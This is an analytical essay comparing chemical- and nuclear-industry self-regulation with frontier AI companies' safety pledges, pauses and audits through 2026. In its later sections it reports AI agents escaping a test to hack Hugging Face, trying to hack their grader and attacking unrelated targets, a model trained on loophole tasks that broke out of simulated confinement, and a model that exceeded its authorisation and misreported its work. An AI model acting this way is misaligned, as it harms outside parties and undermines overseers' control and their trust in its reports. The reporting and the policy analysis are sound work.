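Competition can also make the punishment for cheating harsher, because angry customers have somewhere else to go. If a company caught cheating lost 20 in every later period instead of earning 4, the threshold would be back at 0.4 even with T = 30. The model therefore predicts that competition makes cooperation harder only where it raises the gain from cheating more than the punishment. ChatGPT's quick recovery after the Pentagon dispute suggests that AI is such a market, but one episode is weak evidence. Two older industries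 tried to save a shared reputation after a disaster, and researchers have followed both for decades.

### The chemical industry after Bhopal

The share of people with a favourable view of the American chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. It had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, from emergency planning to waste.

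The codes set out what companies should do but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" but didn't specify an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result to the association, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but hadn't expelled any for breaking the codes by the time researchers first tested the programme.

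In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked without penalties for members that broke its rules. They used a federal register to track the emissions of 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business. Large and well-known companies were more likely to join the program, as we would expect if members wanted to protect a shared reputation. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join.

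Members cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. In a stricter test that allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. King and Lenox acknowledged that members might have looked dirtier at the start only because they reported their emissions more carefully. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the decade, and after 1990 non-members began improving faster while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have helped by drawing outsiders' attention to the companies that hadn't joined.

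Later estimates, for 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, are worse for the programme. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it, while pollution across all the plants fell by about 4% a year. The estimates correct for companies choosing whether to join, partly by using whether a company already belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

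The programme looks better on accidents. Estimates for 2,963 plants over the same years suggest that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year by one method and 0.66 by another. Members apparently kept the part of the promise that outsiders would notice and that partly paid for itself. An explosion makes the news and wrecks the owner's plant, while a steady leak of solvent into the air does neither, even if a public register lists it.

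The programme did protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King studied 735 companies and found that after Responsible Care began, an average accident did negligible damage to other companies' share prices, compared with a fall of about 1.1% in the years between Bhopal and the start of the programme. The time that had passed since Bhopal didn't explain the change, as it might have if investors had been forgetting the disaster. The improvement came from accidents at member companies, which now did less damage to other companies' shares. Members' own shares were no better protected than non-members'.

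Barnett and King thought information explained the recovery in the industry's standing. Members held thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions on advertising, and its emergency centre helped companies respond quickly when something went wrong. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears. If members were also having fewer accidents, some of this reassurance was deserved. But the industry's standing recovered without any sign that membership had made companies pollute less.

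King and Lenox had a good explanation for why this can happen. Fishermen who share a fishing ground have to catch fewer fish to preserve the stock. The chemical companies shared a reputation, and a trade association "can protect its members by working to influence perception rather than the problem itself". Membership also hid differences between companies. Outsiders could have learned something from those differences if each company had answered its critics in its own way.

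### Did outside certification help?

In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, decided to require outside certifiers to check members' headquarters and plants, according to Quality Digest. The requirement took effect in 2005. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that the more successful programmes often use third parties. He added that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox had helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

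Two studies found no such improvement. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants, 821 in all, from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period. Two of the three researchers on each paper worked on both, so the studies aren't fully independent, and they could have missed a small effect.

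A likely reason is that certifiers checked whether a company had the required management system, while the codes let it choose its own targets. The auditors in the Gujarat experiment measured pollution, and factories polluted less once auditors reported honestly. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017, but its data come from members, so they can't show what membership contributed.

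Promises to audit AI companies have the same problem. An auditor who confirms that a company has a risk committee and a testing procedure learns little about how dangerous its models are.

### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The president's commission of inquiry told the industry to set and police its own standards, and two months later the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman said that an accident at any American plant would affect all of them, and that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Rees wrote the first detailed history of what followed, *Hostages of Each Other*, and considered it a success for self-regulation.

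In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill described how INPO works, because it was looking for a model for the oil industry. At the time 26 utilities ran 104 reactors on 66 sites. A team of about 20 inspectors visited each site every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 months or more, and the rest were engineers borrowed from other utilities for that one inspection. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including two on site.

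INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and read out every grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, and between 10% and 15% got a 3 or a 4. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant shutting the plant, and INPO hadn't given one since the late 1980s. At the larger dinner, INPO congratulated the best sites and didn't name the others.

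The public never saw the grades, so INPO, unlike Responsible Care, relied on reputation among a room of competent people who had seen the evidence. King and Lenox concluded from the chemical industry that self-regulation probably needs penalties from "informed outsiders". INPO's members were insiders, but they were well informed and two outside bodies backed them.

One was the insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators own jointly and which charges highly rated sites less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer an equivalent system of oversight, and none has tried. The other was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a reactor. INPO met with the NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants.

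The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is an example of how these pressures combine. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including staff asleep at work. INPO found the response of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, too weak and sent more inspectors and letters. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut. A panel of industry figures convened by INPO then condemned the company's recovery plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure alone hadn't fixed the problem in more than two years, and it forced out executives only after the regulator had closed the plant.

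The operators also depended on one another financially. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) describes the Price-Anderson Act, which at the time required about $660 million of cover for harm outside a plant. Private insurance provided part of it, and the rest came from charges that all reactor owners would have to pay after an accident at any one of them. An advertising campaign can help a shared reputation recover, but it would not remove the obligation to pay these charges.

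INPO's record looks good. Emergency shutdowns fell considerably, and collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their level in the 1980s. But every operator belonged, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for the chemical industry. The NRC also became stricter after the accident, which surely explains some of the improvement.

The fear for their shared reputation that led nuclear plant operators to inspect each other also led them to keep information from the public. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, the case began to reveal damning facts about both companies. They settled abruptly under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025).

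### How much did the lack of competition matter?

King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, gave three reasons why INPO worked better than Responsible Care. INPO had fewer members, government regulation limited economic competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In the repeated game, limited competition means that the payoff for defecting (T) is barely larger than the payoff for mutual cooperation (R), because a utility with a monopoly in its own area couldn't take another utility's customers by running its reactor carelessly.

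The lack of competition can't be the whole explanation, because utilities behaved much worse with coal ash, where they had only a voluntary plan, than with nuclear plants, where they had inspectors and a regulator. The ash from coal power stations contains toxic metals. After utilities opposed regulation of this waste, the federal environment agency left it to a voluntary plan run by an industry group. In 2008 an earth dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash.

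Evidence from the nuclear industry points the same way. When American states opened their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of all commercial reactors to independent companies that had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with the ones that stayed under price regulation and found that safety improved after the sales. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected some of the methods and data in this research and found a much smaller improvement, which disappeared when 2008 and 2009 were left out. Neither study found that competition made the reactors more dangerous.

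Hausman explained in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014) that plant managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding incidents. A reactor that shuts down earns nothing, and the owner can't win extra customers by taking a risk, because its electricity is identical to everyone else's. Competition therefore strengthened the commercial reason for care. By then the industry also had INPO and the NRC, so the evidence from plant sales doesn't show what competition would have done without them.

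Competition is more dangerous where carelessness brings in business. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Banks that took more risk on mortgage securities earned more while house prices were rising. Bear Stearns and others badly underestimated how much a fall in prices would hurt them. The agency's chairman then ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

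Pressure to cut costs also tends to hurt the kinds of safety that outsiders can't see. BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, but the risk of a disaster had grown, and in 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board found that BP had measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding falls, instead of the safety of the industrial process, and that in 1999 and again in 2005 it had set a target of cutting budgets by 25%.

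### Which of these conditions do AI companies meet?

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Few members | 26 utilities | Fewer still, but Chinese developers stay outside |
| Carelessness wins no business | Mostly true | False if speed wins customers |
| Competent peers look inside | Every two years at every site | Tests of released models, and the first embedded evaluators |
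| A regulator can act on what peers find | Yes | Not yet |
| Insurers reward good safety grades | Yes | No, for catastrophic accidents |
| Members pay for each other's accidents | Yes, by law | No |

AI companies meet the first condition best. The Frontier Model Forum could read out grades to a much smaller group than INPO does. But INPO covered every reactor in the country, while an accident at a laboratory outside the Forum can damage the reputation of every member.

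The second condition is the biggest obstacle. A careful AI company may release a model months after a careless competitor, and customers can switch in minutes. AI companies resemble the investment banks more than the reactor owners, because the risky choice can bring in revenue for years before anything goes wrong. They would be more like the reactor owners if they had to withdraw an unsafe model at once, as an owner must shut down an unsafe reactor.

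Anthropic and OpenAI have tested each other's models, so peer inspection is possible, but copying INPO would mean having a Google engineer spend two weeks inside Anthropic. Inspections like this were easier for utilities, which had few secrets from each other. When the oil spill commission recommended learning from INPO, Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* objected that oil companies would legitimately worry about exposing proprietary information, and that collective action by their executives raised antitrust problems that regulated utilities hardly face. It added that the oil industry was more fragmented than the nuclear industry and its technology more varied. All of these objections except fragmentation apply at least as strongly to AI. Embedded evaluators from outside the industry avoid the problem of trade secrets, but they lack the operating experience of INPO's inspectors, who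 run reactors themselves.

AI companies have no equivalent of the NRC. California's maximum fine for breaching a published framework is $1 million, which Anthropic would take in in about eight minutes at the revenue rate it had reportedly reached in August. The federal government can do more, and it forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026, but no industry body reports problems to it as INPO does to the NRC. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six ways of governing AI and found that the laboratories' voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design. Rost did all the rating himself, but it is hard to dispute his explanation that the commitments are voluntary because the laboratories designed them that way.

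Insurance could supply some of the missing pressure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that insurers already cover small and medium-sized accidents with AI products. It favours compulsory cover for catastrophes, ideally from an insurer that the leading developers own together, with government approval to protect it from antitrust law. Cristian Trout, who wrote the article, works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he says it didn't fund the research. He concedes that an ordinary commercial insurer covered Three Mile Island before the accident. He thinks the Frontier Model Forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

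FINRA is a more suitable model for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stockbrokers compete fiercely for customers, but American law in effect requires those who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. A voluntary authority without that legal requirement and supervision would be more like Responsible Care.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

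AI companies have been making allowances for competition in their safety policies. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the promise from Anthropic's original policy of September 2023. That policy already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI, after consulting governments.

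The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy extended the exception to cover ordinary rivals. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because it would add little to the overall danger. It would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become and press the US government to act.

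In February 2025 Google DeepMind recommended some of the safeguards in its Frontier Safety Framework to the whole industry, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. It reasoned that some safeguards do society little good unless every company applies them. For example, perfect security for Google's model weights would not stop a thief from stealing an equally dangerous model that a rival had left unprotected.

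OpenAI followed in April 2025 with a clause in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its tests and safeguards for dangerous abilities. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

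Meta's 2025 framework used a different rule with a similar effect. It treated a model as a critical risk only if the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a list of catastrophic attacks. A model would not meet that test if a competitor's model already made the attack possible.

There is a reasonable case for such clauses. A company that promises to hold back regardless of what its rivals do may not be believed, and a promise it would keep is more useful than a stronger one it would drop. In the repeated game, the threat that others will stop holding back also deters cheating, and a matching clause puts that threat in writing.

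But the threat only deters a rival that minds its competitors becoming less careful. A company that races because it cares about its own reputation may be pleased, since it looks better by comparison. It has reason to worry only if it believes an accident would damage the whole industry, or if it fears the catastrophe itself.

Matching clauses also make restraint fragile. Suppose five companies each have an independent 10% chance per year of cutting their safeguards. If their promises are unconditional, each company has a 73% chance of still being careful after three years. If every promise lapses as soon as one company cuts its safeguards, the chance that any company is still careful after three years falls to about 21%. Real clauses are less fragile, since OpenAI promised to stay more protective than its rival and all the clauses require a serious trigger. But each company decides for itself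 whether the trigger has occurred. Rivals' safeguards are hard to see from outside, and a company that is losing customers has a strong incentive to judge them inadequate.

### Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, which went further than adding a matching clause. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic had hoped that the industry would come to agree about the risks, but it hadn't. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also mentioned "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

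Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Google's framework and Anthropic's new policy are consistent with that view.

The new policy gave outsiders more information but fewer commitments to hold the company to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers regular risk reports, what Anthropic may redact from them and review by outsiders. Anthropic (2026) presented the changes as making its decisions more transparent and accountable. But according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026), the company now decides at its own discretion whether to continue development. In terms of the repeated game, the risk reports make others more likely to notice carelessness,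 but a careless company would no longer be breaking a promise.

The policy also became easier to change. Anthropic published four versions between September 2023 and May 2025 and, according to its list, four more between 24 February and 26 May 2026. It marked the changes in some of the later versions, and some of the changes may have been improvements. But rivals cannot rely much on a promise that a company revises every few weeks.

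An Anthropic board member defended the new version as more flexible than "tying" the company "to the mast". Critics could reply that Ulysses, in the *Odyssey*, had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would beg for release when he heard the Sirens. A promise to pause is only useful when competition gives the company a reason not to pause, and that is when Anthropic withdrew it. This reply doesn't fully answer Anthropic's argument, because a company that pauses alone may protect nobody, whereas Ulysses's restraint saved his ship. But Anthropic hadn't shown that pausing would be pointless in every case. Its October 2024 clause already let it loosen its safeguards if a particular rival behaved dangerously, provided it said so and asked the government to intervene. The new policy removed the commitment entirely because of competition in general.

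On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics released a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, along with people who want AI to develop faster. By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed.

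Agreement between such different people is less impressive than it looks, because they had different reasons to sign. A signatory who wants AI to develop faster benefits if the public stops trusting the company that argues for slowing down, while a safety researcher may have signed out of disappointment. The description is also an absolute judgement. A company can be unsafe and still be more careful than its competitors, which is roughly what the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had concluded in July.

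### The response-to-defection test

A company that holds back for the sake of its reputation should keep doing so as long as people reward it. The evidence suggests that few people rewarded Anthropic's promise to pause. The week Anthropic dropped it, Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States because of the dispute with the Pentagon. The November statement was timed to hurt Anthropic when its reputation mattered most to its share price, but the shares had still risen 26% by the end of the month. The people who cared most about the promise did punish Anthropic for dropping it, but they were too few, or their opinion mattered too little, to affect its income much.

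Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause that week but kept its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, even though it lost a government contract and a competitor was ready to take its place. Its argument for dropping the pause also applied to the ban, since its refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from using AI. We would expect this difference from a company that cares about its reputation, because millions of people could understand a refusal to build weapons and few were following the details of a scaling policy. We would also expect it from a company that holds some principles whatever the consequences, or from one weighing its commercial losses, since losing one customer costs far less than losing a place at the frontier.

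Whether a company that fears catastrophe would hold back alone depends on whether doing so would make the world safer. Anthropic says it wouldn't have, and nobody outside the company has seen evidence that would settle the question. The February decision is therefore weak evidence about how sincerely Anthropic's leaders fear a catastrophe, but better evidence that neither their fear nor their reputation was enough to make the company keep a burdensome promise once its rivals were moving quickly.

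OpenAI, Google and Meta made their promises conditional from early on, so a change in their safeguards may not count as breaking a promise. OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check, because the company has to announce when it uses the clause. If a rival releases a dangerous model and OpenAI weakens its safeguards without announcing it, OpenAI will have broken a specific commitment. An announcement would let outsiders ask whether the rival's conduct justified the change.

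## What did companies give up after their leaders called for a slower pace in 2026?

In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief science officer said that stopping its training "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Firstpost. Over the next nine months, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for the whole industry to slow down. In November, Anthropic put off training its next model for at least six weeks, although no rival had agreed to do the same. By then OpenAI had paused some of its own training twice and cancelled a model shortly before its release.

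### From an accident to a call for restraint

In July an OpenAI agent broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent ran on two of OpenAI's advanced models and attacked Hugging Face to reach a goal of the test, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. It used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI publicly admitted the incident on 21 July, a week after Hugging Face noticed the intrusion.

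Amodei described a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. They also tried to hack the grader, the program that scored their performance. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, one of the outside groups OpenAI brought in, thought the agents were chasing a high score and had no long-term scheme. But an agent that will break into a company to get a better test score is dangerous whatever its long-term aims.

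Anthropic then tested whether training could produce such behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn a score, so a task with a loophole can reward it for cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 environments with such loopholes. The researchers put the model into simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident, with another AI playing the outside world. It broke out of its simulated confinement and attacked simulated companies. It was also willing to give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as bad in the cybersecurity simulations.

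More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Amodei signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours, Nolan reported.

Amodei's own essay followed on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in July could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, but now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

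1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of "unchecked" progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

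Altman endorsed the call, as Israel National News reported in *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, and so did Musk and Hassabis. Zuckerberg thought companies already had enough reason to move safely. If he is right, there is no collective action problem to solve, but the summer's incidents are evidence against his view. One of Meta's own models hacked another company during a test after someone mistakenly left the internet connected.

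Trump rejected the idea. He said that concerns about AI were exaggerated and that the US would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches 'extensive' review after multiple rogue agent incidents*.

### What became of the three steps

Anthropic carried out the first step quickly. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six people from METR had employee-like access and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information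 and ask it to delay publication.

These limits fall short of the access the companies had promised, as Mowshowitz complained. Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the company removed information because it was secret or because it was embarrassing.

The arrangement has nevertheless produced at least one finding that is awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive is asking everyone to slow down. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic's invitation, METR estimated that the ability of the company's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that the researchers credited much of the acceleration to help from AI.

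Work on the second step had started before Amodei proposed it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They originally wanted the federal government to oversee it, but the White House told them to find consensus within the industry first. The partnership then stalled, and the three companies decided to go ahead alone.

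The companies have announced only that they intend to create the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, though reports differ on how far they have got. OpenAI said on 15 September that it, Google and Anthropic were working to create a body, The Straits Times reported. Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported a target launch of the end of 2026 or early 2027, citing people familiar with the plan. The name was tentative. The Authority is therefore best treated as a proposal until the companies publish its rules and members.

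If the watchdog opens, it is due to set standards for testing and for reporting incidents, and to define what the laboratories' voluntary commitments mean in practice, which would help clarify promises to act "as appropriate". It would also set the qualifications for independent auditors, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. Those reportedly being considered as scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's AI testing centre and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject well, but Barnes could be advising on qualifications that her own organisation has to meet.

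The White House Accord of 29 September is the only joint commitment that rival companies actually signed that month. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, and so did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The single page asks for four layers of control:

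- controls inside the company that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports

Amodei's essay had warned of "catastrophic damage". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the text of the Accord, which calls for companies to develop AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". Reputation was evidently a reason that all six signatories, and a president who thinks the fears are exaggerated, could endorse. The wording is weaker evidence of any one signatory's private motives, because each had to accept a text that suited the others. The Accord also covers biological and chemical threats, so reassuring customers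 was probably not its only purpose.

However, it sets no limit on pace, and no law enforces it. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The Accord now has deadlines. On 3 December the White House said the six companies had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will therefore choose their auditors up to a month before anyone has settled the standards the auditors are supposed to apply.

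Governments made some progress on the third step. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to share information about AI risks. Amodei welcomed a hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents, but neither measure limits how fast anyone builds AI.

### What did the restraint cost?

OpenAI and Anthropic made nearly all the sacrifices on record. Musk and Hassabis supported a slower pace, but their companies are not known to have paused.

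| Company | Step | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training pause, announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models; its largest planned run stayed on hold |
| Anthropic | Training pause, announced 31 August | Several weeks of training in its riskier environments |
| OpenAI | Second pause, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models for a time |
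| OpenAI | Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | A release planned for October |
| Anthropic | Delay to its next model, announced 30 November | At least six weeks before pretraining, the first stage of training, can begin |
| Anthropic | Waiting period, announced 30 November | 14 days before a new frontier model can help to improve future ones |
| Anthropic | Hold on general releases, announced 30 November | Some sales |

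Most of what companies gave up is hard to measure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its one useful figure is that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work, or about one extra chip for every five running an agent under test. Because this extra computing is ongoing, it is better evidence of a sacrifice than a temporary pause. But OpenAI didn't tell Reuters when its two-week slowdown had begun, so outsiders can't check even the dates.

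After The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the company confirmed the decision. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. The Journal also reported that the model was more deceptive than the previous one, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026). The timing was awkward because OpenAI made the decision public a day before its annual developer conference.

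The loss was fairly small, though. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two cheaper models the week before the cancellation. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, so customers waited at most about six weeks longer than planned for a better flagship. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra about a month after determining, on 7 August, that Astra might have reached "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its safety framework.

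Six weeks is a larger loss at the start of a model's development. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called it "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of that lead.

The delay looks smaller when compared with the speed of development. If METR's estimate held for all of Anthropic's work and the company stopped everything for six weeks, it would still make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92. That is 77% more than in a full year at the old pace. Anthropic actually delayed only the pretraining of one model and kept improving the others. Amodei had said in September that progress would "still seem fast" under his plan, and so far he has been right.

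The hold on releases is the hardest item to assess. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report, says that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and that holding back launches had caused "costly delays". It adds that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its best ones. Customers saw no sign of a slowdown. On 17 November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and Google's Gemini 4 also reached the public that autumn.

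### Could the companies have done this for profit?

Commercial interest can explain much of what they did. GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions and misreported its work, and a paying customer would object to both. Anthropic said it was using its six weeks mainly to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment. The weights are its most valuable property, and a better-aligned model is a better product. After the share sale, Amodei also had more money to pay for a delay, and a company that leads the rankings loses less by waiting than one that is behind.

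The companies also acted where no customer would notice, which is hard to explain this way. All the break-ins that companies disclosed that summer happened during testing. Cancelling a release protects users from a bad model, but it doesn't stop an agent from attacking outsiders from inside a laboratory. OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's waiting period address that danger. OpenAI said that a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused in August because they didn't yet meet its new security requirements, and it gave priority to safety research when it restarted them.

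Profit could still explain some of these internal measures. A company whose agents hack strangers faces lawsuits and angry governments, so it has to prevent another incident like the one involving Hugging Face whether or not its leaders fear catastrophe. Profit gives a company reason to do enough to avoid the next scandal, but it doesn't easily explain a delay that no incident prompted, which is how Amodei described Anthropic's.

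Anthropic did something similar in April, before the scandals. After faulty training tasks had begun to outpace its checks, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Anthropic disclosed the freeze on 31 August, so it earned no public admiration for it for more than four months.

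That makes the April freeze better evidence of sincerity than anything the company announced in November. The evidence is still imperfect, because faulty tasks produce worse models and Anthropic feared that well-resourced attackers would target its systems. The company also told the story just when it needed to reassure people about its own agents' break-ins. But it admitted mistakes in its account. It had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because that could teach a model to hide its thinking, and its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed tasks.

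The earlier Bayes example can help estimate how much the November delay should change an outsider's mind. Suppose again that the three motives start out equally likely, and that the chance of a publicised six-week delay is 0.3 for a company that mainly fears catastrophe, 0.2 for one that mainly wants a good reputation and 0.15 for one that mainly wants profit. The last figure is higher than before because the company gains some security from the delay. The probabilities then become 46% for fear of catastrophe, 31% for reputation and 23% for commercial interest. These figures are invented, but they show why an announced delay whose benefits offset some of the company's losses should leave a reader unsure of its motive.

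### Whom would the proposals bind?

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that builds its own successors, and a slower pace at the frontier. He wanted the risk assessments to cover models that companies use only internally, and the government to be able to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

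The limit on AI that improves itself would restrict Anthropic's own most valuable process. If METR is right that AI's help explains much of the company's acceleration, a strict limit would slow Anthropic more than a competitor that uses AI less in its research. A company trying only to burden its rivals would want a rule that slowed them more than itself. The 14-day waiting period is a weak version of such a limit, and Anthropic calls it experimental and decides for itself which models count as advancing the frontier. But the company adopted it before asking a legislature to impose a limit on others.

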